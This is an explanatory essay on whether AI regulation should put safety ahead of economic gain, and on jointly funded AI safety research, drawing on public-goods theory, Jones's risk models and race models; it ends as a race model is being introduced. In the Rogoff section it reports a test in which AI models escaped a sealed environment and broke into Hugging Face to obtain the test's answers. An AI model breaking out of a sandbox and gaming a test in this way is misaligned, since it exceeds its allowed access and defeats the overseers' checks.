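# AI regulation for safety or for economic gain, and the case for joint public investment in AI safety

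## The claim, the proposal and the terms of the dispute

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and official institutions that governments use to control how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it. Most of it is only a few years old, and governments are already rewriting it. By May 2026, European Union lawmakers had agreed to postpone the toughest duties in their AI Act, some of them until 2028. The US federal government had turned towards lighter rules of its own and towards overriding state rules. Philipp Paech, who teaches financial law at the London School of Economics, describes a common pattern of regulating and then hesitating.

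Much of the hesitation arises because governments want AI to be safe but also want economic gains from it, in growth, industry and jobs. When a rule helps one aim and hurts the other, someone has to decide which matters more.

The claim is that governments should judge AI rules first by whether they keep a fast-moving technology safe and governed, and only then by the growth or industrial lead they bring. The proposal is that the governments of different countries should jointly fund AI safety research and AI governance. Safety research here means technical work to make AI systems reliable, test them for dangerous abilities and limit the harm they can do. Governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI.

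Many people hold both views, but neither entails the other. A government could put safety ahead of growth and still spend all its money at home, because it distrusts foreign partners or thinks strict domestic law achieves more than research. A government that cares mostly about growth could still pay into a shared research fund. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives it a reason to do so. The paper, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is a research agenda and not a policy programme. It argues that competitors lose little or nothing by sharing much of what safety researchers learn, and that doubts about safety are slowing the adoption of AI. A minister could accept that reasoning and still oppose any new duty on AI companies.

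### The premises behind putting safety first

The claim about priorities rests on five premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause severe harm.
2. Some of that harm would cross borders.
3. Markets, and states acting alone, provide too little protection against it.
4. Delay is costly.
5. The growth that a country gives up by regulating is smaller than the harm it avoids.

The worry about severe harm centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People might misuse these models, for instance to break into computer systems or develop weapons. The models might also cause harm that nobody intended, which alignment aims to prevent by getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. The Singapore Consensus reports that on some benchmarks models already surpass PhD-level experts in skills relevant to biological and chemical misuse. These benchmarks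 measure skills rather than actual attacks, so the worry is as much about possible harm as about harm that has already occurred.

AI can cause harm across borders because a person in one country can use a model that a company runs in another. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it and nobody can recall the copies. Harm to people in other countries is an externality, which is economists' term for a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person or country taking an action. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, conclude that national regulation may fail to manage AI's risks even inside the country that adopts it, because developments elsewhere will still affect its people.

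The argument about underprovision borrows from the economics of public goods. A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that others cannot easily be kept from using. Gardels reported in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 applied the idea to AI safety. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so it invests too little in them. They add that countries are tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it.

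AI safety is an imperfect fit for the definition of a public good, as Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge. Knowledge about safety spreads easily, but the computing power and specialists that produce it are scarce, and those used by one project are unavailable to others. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, which gives a state a reason to keep them to itself. The market also supplies some safety work. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, point out that alignment work has commercial value as well as safety value, and they advise governments to support specifically the work that reduces accidents and misuse. The premise that the market undersupplies safety is therefore stronger for protection that benefits third parties than for the reliability that paying customers demand.

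The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, a July 2026 editorial, notes that the United States got its food and drug regulator after muckraking journalists had exposed abuses, and its securities regulator during the Great Depression. AI has not yet caused a calamity on that scale, it says, but it might. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) compares waiting to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up. But it also calls the choice between bad rules now and lost control later a false one, because governments get more than one attempt. That argument is persuasive where damage is reversible and a regulator can catch up with a product already on sale, but much less so for a dangerous open-weight model, because copies remain in circulation whatever the law later requires.

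Most opponents of the claim dispute its comparison between growth and harm, which can be read in two ways. The strict reading is that safety outranks growth, so no economic gain could justify any added risk. Hardly anyone defends that position for other technologies. The second reading is that growth counts, but the harm at stake is large enough to outweigh it. On this reading, a rule pays for itself when d × H is greater than C, where C is the yearly output the rule costs, H is the loss from a disaster, and d is the amount by which the rule lowers the disaster's yearly probability.

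Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year, a rule costs it 0.1% of output, or $30 billion, and the disaster the rule is meant to prevent would cost $3 trillion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost $30 trillion, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is enough. Two people can agree about what a rule costs and still disagree about whether to adopt it, because they differ on how bad the worst case is or whether the rule would do anything to prevent it. If the Singapore Consensus is right that unreliable AI agents are putting off buyers, some safety rules would also raise output, which would reduce the conflict between safety and economic gain.

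Some of the premises matter more than others. The case for putting safety first would fail if the harm were not severe, or if the lost growth outweighed the harm avoided. But even if the harm stayed within one country, that country's government would still have reason to regulate its own companies.

### What joint funding adds, and what it is not

The proposal to share the cost also assumes that governments achieve more by funding safety together than through separate national efforts. Cross-border investment can be money, staff or computing power that several governments commit to a shared programme. One argument for it is that a finding everyone can use needs to be made only once. Another is that each government has less reason to free ride when its contribution is tied to those of others.

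Ho and colleagues sketched such a programme, the AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have its own engineers and substantial computing power, get access to the leading companies' models by agreement, and attract researchers who might otherwise never work on safety. They also saw two serious drawbacks. Companies might refuse deep access for fear that outsiders would copy their models, and the project might draw safety specialists away from the laboratories that build the systems. In their chart of functions and goals, they marked safety research "maybe" for making development safe and "no" for harmonising regulation and managing geopolitical risk.

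Another objection to a joint fund starts from the public-goods argument itself. Blomquist and colleagues note that a powerful state may have enough resources, and enough to gain, to supply a public good whatever others do. Where that is true, a joint fund adds less than its advocates suppose. But Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting alone may intensify the race between them.

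Public debate often runs joint investment together with three other arrangements that ask quite different things of governments.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the computation used to train a model, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban some research. Because a treaty of this kind restricts what its members may do, it needs inspectors and penalties more than a research budget. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that careful developers gain the competitive advantage once breaking the rules leaves a developer worse off than following them. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact can work without trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because each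 side needs only enough confidence that the other is also held back.

Under harmonised regulation, countries bring their domestic rules into line with one another, as they do in civil aviation. The main safety benefit is to limit regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving an activity to wherever the rules are weakest. Countries can harmonise their rules without pooling research money, and vice versa.

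The most far-reaching option is a joint project in which member states would develop the most capable AI systems together and decide among themselves how much effort goes into safety. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) judges that this would take perhaps unprecedented coordination, and that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member. It would reduce risk only indirectly, by allowing more resources to go into preparing for it. A safety fund has a narrower purpose and threatens its members less, so evidence that governments would never build AI together is only weak evidence that they would refuse to test it together.

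### Three meanings of the economic prize

Opponents of strict rules warn that they would cost a country the economic prize, but the phrase covers at least three things.

The most general economic gain is growth from using AI in hospitals, offices and factories. A country can have this growth without having any frontier developers. Sebastian Mallaby, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026), suggests that the contest between the United States and China may depend less on which country builds the smartest model first than on which puts AI to work across its economy.

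Hosting the AI industry is a narrower goal. It brings headquarters, skilled jobs, investment and tax revenue. Politicians usually have this goal in mind when they speak of national competitiveness, meaning a country's ability to attract and keep AI companies, capital and talent and to stay level with or ahead of rivals. Strict duties on developers threaten these benefits most directly, because companies can move. The same duties might barely affect growth from using AI if the models remain on sale.

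The remaining prize goes to the country whose rules others copy. A country seeking it is trying to export its regulation, so regulating too little would defeat the purpose.

Britain under Rishi Sunak is the clearest case. In June 2023 Sunak, then prime minister, proposed both a research centre and a regulatory body for AI in Britain when he met President Joe Biden, according to The Spectator's *Don't stifle AI* (2023). Days later, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023), he told technology executives that he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He promised £100 million for a safety research taskforce and said this was more than any other government was spending. He also named growth as one of his five priorities and promised to make Britain the best country in the world for technology businesses.

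The British government meant safety and economic gain to support each other. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) infers from government documents that ministers hoped leadership in regulation would attract AI companies and spread British values abroad. But wanting to host the industry gave ministers a reason to keep the rules light. Freddie Hayward (2023) reported in the *New Statesman* that by November Sunak was promising not to rush to regulate and trying to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies, while using a summit at Bletchley Park to present Britain as a world leader in regulating them.

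The Economist's *How Britain can become an AI superpower* (2023) welcomed his enthusiasm but doubted that the plan was enough. It argued that Britain, outside the EU, could write a pragmatic set of rules that other medium-sized countries might adopt. It weighed this against the country's modest size, the steady pull of America on capital, people and ideas, and the loss of access to the EU's single market. Britain was also short of computing power. The government had talked of spending £900 million on a supercomputer in Edinburgh, while Amazon alone was spending about $25 billion a year on computing.

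Market size matters because foreign companies follow a country's rules when they need its customers. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says Britain can lead when it offers ideas that favour innovation but lacks the market power to enforce restrictions. Britain also faced competition for leadership in AI regulation. Sanchez Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, noted that the EU was close to finishing its AI Act and that Japan had had a framework much like Britain's since 2019.

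The bid fell short. Isabel Hardman of *The Spectator* wrote after the summit that Sunak had to acknowledge that Britain would not lead the world on AI regulation. She noted that Britain and the United States were setting up separate safety institutes, although he had earlier proposed a single one. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* judged the event more favourably but found that other countries had humoured his hopes of leadership as much as they embraced them. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* found no obvious downside for Britain in having tried. Three years later the advice to British ministers has changed, and Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends building national strengths and alliances that give a middle power some leverage. Britain's experience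 counts against expecting a large reward for writing the world's rules, but it has little bearing on whether those rules would have made anyone safer.

### Three positions

Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard professor and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued for putting safety first in an August 2026 column, *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*. He began with an incident from the previous month, in which two OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. The developers had weakened the models' safeguards for the test. Rogoff concedes that the incident was unrepresentative and did no serious harm, but he takes it as evidence of how AI can magnify small human errors.

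His main argument is that regulators will make mistakes and some rules will be too strict, but governments can correct them, whereas the results of rushing may be permanent. The industry warns that regulation would make America lose ground to China. He replies that no lead lasts, because China has repeatedly copied or stolen American advances, and that a permanent race is likely to end in disaster. He writes that winning "will matter little" if it creates hazards that no country can contain.

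But if advances are copied that easily, American rules alone cannot keep dangerous systems out of the world. Rogoff accepts that lasting safety will need some international cooperation, modelled on nuclear arms control, but he does not ask for a joint research fund. He also does not estimate how much regulation would reduce growth, and his asymmetry will not persuade someone who believes that a lost lead would be as permanent as the harm from an accident.

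Martin Wolf of the *Financial Times* agrees with much of the diagnosis but is much less hopeful. In a June 2026 column, which the Irish Times carried as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, he concluded that AI is definitely dangerous, that governments should certainly try to regulate it, and that they will probably fail. He argues that citizens of a democracy have a right to decide how to manage dangerous inventions, and rejects the view that society must embrace whatever technology offers because growth depends on it. His pessimism comes from the historian Niall Ferguson's account of two simultaneous races, one among a few companies and the other between the United States and China. Washington leaves the companies alone largely because of China, so the two countries have to reach an agreement before the companies can be controlled. Wolf proposes a disarmament treaty between them.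 He is encouraged only by the possibility that public fear of disruption may make room for regulation.

President Donald Trump's executive order seeking to override state AI laws is the plainest expression of the view that national lead comes first. The Regulatory Review describes the order as an act "in the name of national competitiveness". People who hold this view can accept that AI is dangerous and still argue that rules binding only one side hand the technology to a rival who will be less careful with it. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, reports that many in Washington believe China is unwilling or unable to regulate its AI industry, but it considers it a fallacy to conclude from this that domestic rules would hold America back. The administration has given safety some attention, and by July 2026 it was working with AI companies on voluntary standards, according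 to The Economist.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Incident records and controlled tests show what AI systems have done and can do. They are evidence about whether severe harm is possible, but they cannot establish the probability of a disaster that has no precedent. Records that identify the countries of the developer, the attacker and the victims also show how much of the harm crosses borders.

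Whether markets and individual states provide too little protection is partly a theoretical question. Mathematical models of racing competitors show when cutting corners benefits them, and laboratory games test whether people behave as the models predict. Spending records show how much companies and governments put into safety, but judging whether that is too little requires an estimate of what more spending would achieve. The best evidence on the harm from delay comes from earlier technologies and treaties, where historians can compare early action with late action.

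Studies of how regulation has affected investment, new companies and the use of technology can test the claim about lost growth. They need to separate the three prizes, because a law that drives away developers may not affect the productivity of the businesses that buy their models. Even with perfect figures, people would still have to judge how much guaranteed growth to give up for protection against an unlikely catastrophe. Surveys can measure how the public makes that trade-off, but they can't show that the public is right.

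The evidence on joint funding comes from past shared scientific programmes and from the budgets and output of the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models but usually have no power to regulate. It is hard to estimate what the members would have spent and discovered separately. Wolf's prediction of failure is about diplomacy, and can be tested by looking at which agreements the United States, China and other governments have signed and then carried out.

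## Economic theory: who pays for safety and how much it is worth

A government that pays for AI safety research bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people in other countries. Economists have a well-developed theory of how much governments spend in that position and how far that spending falls short of what would be best for all of them. More recently, they have begun to estimate what protection against an AI catastrophe is worth and how much growth a society should give up to get it.

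### Why governments acting alone spend too little

The American economist Paul Samuelson published the basic rule in 1954. A shopper buys bread until another loaf is worth less than its price. But everybody uses a public good at the same time, so one more unit is worth the sum of what each user gains from it. Countries that want the best result for the whole group should therefore fund safety research until

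MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB is the marginal benefit to each country, the harm that one more unit of research prevents there, and MC is the marginal cost of that unit. A government that counts only its own citizens compares its own MB with MC, so it funds less research than it would if it counted the benefit to every country.

Suppose $1 of research spares each of ten equal countries 30 cents of expected harm. A country that pays alone spends $1 to save 30 cents, so none will pay alone. If each contributes 10 cents, together they avoid $3 of expected harm, and each comes out 20 cents ahead. But each would come out 30 cents ahead if the other nine covered the full dollar, so each is tempted to free ride.

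If one large country instead receives 40% of the benefit, or $1.20, and the other nine receive 20 cents each, the large country will pay for the research by itself and the others can benefit for free. Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged" in his 1965 book on collective action, which Blomquist and colleagues draw on.

Even a privileged group gets too little protection, because returns diminish. Suppose the first dollar brings $3 of total benefit, and this falls by 10 cents with every billion dollars spent. Together the countries should spend $20 billion, the point at which another dollar brings only $1 of benefit. But the large country stops at $5 billion, because its own share of the next dollar's benefit has fallen to $1, even though that dollar would still bring the group $2.50. It has then gained $5.5 billion of protection for its $5 billion, while the nine free riders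 have gained $8.25 billion of protection without spending anything.

The economist Hal Varian found the same pattern in teams who share responsibility for a computer system. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, he proves that when reliability depends on total effort, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. This result depends on his simple assumptions about costs, and in practice several countries usually contribute something. But the model still matters for the design of a joint fund, because in it the main contributor cuts its own effort by one unit for every unit that others add. If the nine smaller countries gave $3 billion with no conditions, the large one would cut its spending to $2 billion and the total would stay at $5 billion. To raise the total, the fund has to make each member's payment depend on the others', or collect more from the nine than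 the large country would have spent anyway.

A government that moves first and can commit to paying nothing may shift the bill to a country that values safety less. In Varian's model, total spending is then no higher than when everyone chooses at once. He also finds that, with identical members, total voluntary spending stays constant as the group grows while the ideal total rises, so separate national spending falls further short as more countries stand to benefit.

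### When effort adds up and when it does not

All of this assumes that contributions add up, as bricks do in a wall. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the problem changes when they combine in other ways. With x for each country's effort, the supply of the good may be:

- the sum of efforts, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- the weakest link, or the smallest x
- the best shot, or the largest x

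In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) applied these distinctions to international problems. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the sum of all countries' efforts. Eradicating polio depends on the country that does least, since the virus can spread again from there. A single capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone.

Hirshleifer found that voluntary provision falls short by less under the weakest-link rule than under the best-shot rule. A country can't free ride under the weakest-link rule because its own failure lowers everybody's protection, whereas under the best-shot rule only one country has to act and the rest can leave it to do so. However, under the weakest-link rule no country gains by doing more than the least careful one, so a group can get stuck at a low level of effort, even zero, although all its members would prefer a higher one.

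AI safety includes goods of every type. A research breakthrough is closest to a best shot, because once somebody finds a method, others can use it. Blomquist and colleagues give the examples of formal verification (mathematically proving that a system behaves as specified) and techniques that keep models reliable in unfamiliar conditions. One rich country might pay for such work alone, but joint funding is necessary if the work costs more than it is worth to any single government. Much ordinary research advances through many small findings instead, so it is closer to a sum, and a large country will fund some of it but not enough.

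One team can write a good safety test and give it away, but a set of tests that covers many languages, uses and dangers grows with the number of contributors. Blomquist and colleagues therefore class the development of common assessment standards as an aggregate effort. Governments could sensibly share the cost of developing common tests, and each could then pay to run them on the models its own companies build.

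Protecting a model's trained parameters from theft is mostly a weakest-link good. If several companies hold equally dangerous models, a thief only needs to break into the least protected one, and extra security at the best-protected company won't stop him. The companies already have commercial reasons to pay for security, and their host governments have military ones, so they need a common minimum standard more than a shared budget.

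National rules follow the same logic when developers can move between countries, though which countries count as links depends on the danger. Few states have the chips and specialists to host the training of a frontier model, so only their rules matter for that purpose, but someone could misuse an open-weight model from almost any country. A review of *Why Cooperate?* draws a similar contrast between climate change, where Monaco's emissions make no real difference, and polio, where every country has to take part.

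Money helps with a weak link when the government there is willing to regulate but cannot afford the staff and equipment. The review points out that weakest-link goods give every nation a reason to support the development and stability of the others. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks, with the Global Environment Facility as one precedent. A grant will do much less when a government deliberately keeps its rules weak to attract companies. In that case, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that democracies should make access to their markets conditional on verifiable safety standards. This costs taxpayers little, but it gives democracies no leverage over a developer who does not need those customers.

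Varian's analysis of liability also supports a common standard here. When the parties' efforts add up, a court can get the best result by holding liable the party that could have prevented the failure at the lowest cost. Under the weakest-link rule this generally fails, and the court does better to set a level of due care and penalise anyone who falls below it. With a published standard, everyone also knows which of the many possible levels of effort to aim for.

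### Where AI safety departs from the theory

In a March 2025 paper, Blomquist and co-authors from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Chinese and other institutions proposed a research agenda but no specific policies. Their most useful idea is to separate safety itself from the tools that produce it. If the risk of an AI disaster falls, nobody can exclude a country from the benefit. But a company can patent a safety technique, and a government can classify one. Economists use the term "club good" for something that many can share but whose owner can exclude others, such as a satellite network.

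A joint fund that controls useful tools can offer its members early access to them. This gives countries a selfish reason to join, which complicates the prediction that everyone will free ride. The drawback is that outsiders keep building less safe systems in the meantime, and their accidents may affect members too.

A harder problem is that some safety research also makes models more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Their paper lists work that governments can separate from capabilities fairly cleanly, including testing protocols, incident response procedures, and shutdown mechanisms. It lists technical alignment research, reliability improvements, and supervision methods that scale with models' abilities as entangled with capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares the work that rivals can share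 to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange.

Theory gives a strong reason to pool money for fundamental alignment research, because one success could protect everyone. However, this is also the work that rival governments will be most reluctant to share. A fund limited to tests and standards would be much easier to agree on, but it might leave the largest gap unfilled. Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing research through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing principles while protecting technical details. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe capability work as safety work. A safety fund would give developers another reason to do this.

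They also have political reservations. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems may find it easier to avoid their own responsibility. Companies that expect to have to give away their findings may spend less on research. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to their development, as many did with limits on emissions. Climate negotiators answered that complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", and an AI fund would probably need a similar principle.

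### How much risk growth is worth

None of this shows how large the marginal benefits are. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, began with an extreme choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by a rate g each year but has a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run it. Another year is worth the risk as long as

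δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the United States Jones puts v at about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. He assumes growth of 10% a year, five times the American norm. A 1% risk then costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, and society should run the AI. A 2% risk costs 12%, and society should turn it off at once. Jones says plainly that he made both risk figures up to show how much depends on them.

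People value their lives more as they get richer, so v rises, and at the 1% risk society should stop running the AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

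Countries at different income levels would therefore disagree even if they shared the same beliefs about the danger. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, Americans should refuse the gamble. For a country with half of American consumption, the best choice under the same formula is to run the AI for more than five years. A poorer country may therefore see a rich country's safety policy as one that makes sense only at higher incomes.

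Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when AI is adopted. With γ at 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. Infinite consumption would raise this only to 7.1%, because the benefit of consumption has an upper limit. If AI also brought medical progress that halved the ordinary death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%, because longer lives would make up for a greater risk of death.

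Concern for future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones discounts the future less in the version with infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings no medical gains, because more is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. Many readers will take the 91% figure as a reason to doubt the model. The model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people's instincts differ and would lead to lower limits.

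### How much to spend on reducing it

In the 2023 paper society can only use the AI or refuse it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that development will go ahead and lets society buy down the danger. He derives a rule for the share of income, s, that it should spend:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or around 180 years of consumption. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, which Jones considers cautious values, the formula gives 1.8% of GDP.

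In his full calculation, the risk depends on how much is spent. The baseline is a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which for the United States would be nearly $5 trillion a year. This would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

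| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk of extinction that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
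| Future people count as much as one more population of today's size | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The safety budget shrinks when safety work is ineffective, because the money would achieve little, and also when it is very effective, because less money is needed. Giving even modest weight to future people nearly doubles the budget. Their interests all favor spending more here, because the choice is about reducing the danger rather than whether to have the technology.

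The amounts are very large because the model assigns a monetary value to the life of everyone in the country. Jones compares them with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of them. The comparison shows that societies do make sacrifices on this scale, although in the pandemic people could see their neighbours dying. Jones himself says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

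Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a figure of the same order by a different method. They find that a planner who sees even a 1% chance of doom would permanently give up at least 10% of annual consumption to eliminate it. Because complete safety is not available, this figure is an upper limit on what protection could be worth, not a budget. Gardels reported that the scientists who met in Venice in 2024 wanted global funds for safety and verification research that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. Their target depends on the size of the industry, whereas Jones's depends on the number of lives at risk.

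Jones treats society as a single payer, but his equation can also be applied to countries with separate budgets. If two economies the size of America's share one risk and one body of research, and each considers only its own people, each spends about 9% of GDP. That is well below the 15.8% it would spend if it were alone, because it relies on the other's research. If they agree on a joint budget, each spends about 13%, and the remaining risk falls from roughly 0.64% to 0.58%. In this example, the gain from cooperating is smaller than the gain from either country starting to spend at all.

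### Adopting more slowly

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology consider waiting instead of spending. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch one by one from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new one will lead to a disaster. If it does, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. An industry should switch when

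this year's gain > μ × λ × η × the lasting loss if it is trapped

In this formula, μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. (Jones uses the same letter for something else.) In their example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half the industries that switch would be unable to switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

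If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, the best path takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every industry. If the new one grows at 3.8%, it takes almost 60. In this model, a better technology should be adopted more slowly because its potential damage grows along with its abilities, while a short delay sacrifices little when the long-run benefits are so large. The size of this effect depends heavily on the chosen numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, so damage that grows at 3.8% has almost the same present value however far off it is. For an industry whose damage would be twice its output, the loss from being trapped with the new technology at the outset equals 121 years of output at the slower growth rate and 550 years at the faster one. If the damage is smaller than the industry's output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

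In this model, private companies switch to the new technology too early because they ignore harm to others. They may also switch in the wrong order, since a harmful use can still be profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each industry would correct both mistakes, while a single tax rate would slow every industry without changing the order. Where regulators cannot tax each industry separately, they can keep the technology out of the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen. This supports putting safety first in particular uses but gives little support to slowing all uses equally. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption may become the best policy if regulation or something else can prevent misuse. Successful safety research would then bring growth forward.

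Acemoglu and Lensman's weakest assumption is that society learns how dangerous a technology is simply by waiting. If people learn mainly by using it, holding it back also slows the learning. Acemoglu and Lensman accept this, and Joshua Gans has since built a model in which learning from adoption generally favours moving faster. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans also finds that making companies liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. That is plausible for a biased lending program or a faulty medical device. But liability is a poor deterrent against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave no court to hear the case, and it is difficult to enforce against a developer in another country.

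All these models also leave out rivals who might press ahead while one society waits. Race models, such as the one in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), cover this case.

### Whether unknown probabilities make the sums arbitrary

One objection is that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so an economist can get any answer by choosing the right input. The objection looks serious in Jones's first model, where raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of rapid growth to immediate shutdown. Surveys do not solve the problem, because they collect opinions about an event that has never happened. In one that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk among more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Acemoglu and Lensman made a reasonable guess, not a measurement, when they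 started from a similar 10% and doubled it to allow for lesser disasters.

Jones responds by running the 2025 model 10 million times with different values. He draws the initial risk evenly from between 0% and 2%, and varies the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he raises the upper limit of the risk to 10%, the average rises to 20.7%. Because the average depends so much on the range he chose, 8.1% is not a reliable estimate of what a country ought to spend. The runs better support the weaker claim Jones made to Gilson (2026) of Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1% of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

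Some decisions also depend less than others on the probability of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between making its AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Shifting some of the customers' share to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one case and from 25% to 14% in another. In both cases, the laboratory should start taking computing power from capability research as well at the same point, so a regulator might be able to decide who should pay for safety before anyone agrees on how likely catastrophe is. Gan stresses that the figures come from a scenario based on judgments about risk. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed rule before knowing how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also advances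 capabilities.

Neither reply will satisfy someone who thinks the risk is tiny. Jones estimates that the first dollar spent in his model's baseline buys about $3 of protection, so it would not be worth spending if the risk were below about a third of 1%, or if safety work were less than a third as effective as he assumes. The second possibility deserves more attention than it gets, because no data support the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The model also assumes that the first dollars do the most good, but a small budget might achieve nothing if safety depends on a single expensive breakthrough.

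The size of the risk also affects who should pay. If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, the first dollar buys a country like the United States only about 30 cents of protection, so it should not spend that dollar alone. The same dollar would buy ten such countries $3 of protection in total, as in the example of the ten equal countries above. The world does not have ten economies that large, so the true multiple is lower than ten. But when the risk is too low to justify one country paying alone and still high enough to justify paying jointly, safety research is worth funding only if governments share the cost.

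## Models of countries and companies racing

A country that slows its AI companies for safety may fall behind a rival that does not. Economists and philosophers study this problem with race models, in which competitors choose between developing AI faster and developing it more safely. In the earliest one, competitors are fully careful only if they have a comfortable lead or care little about who wins. In some models from 2026, rivals hold back voluntarily under certain conditions, while in others they race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off.

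### Teams that trade safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI causes no disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, while a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser. Here e is the level of enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

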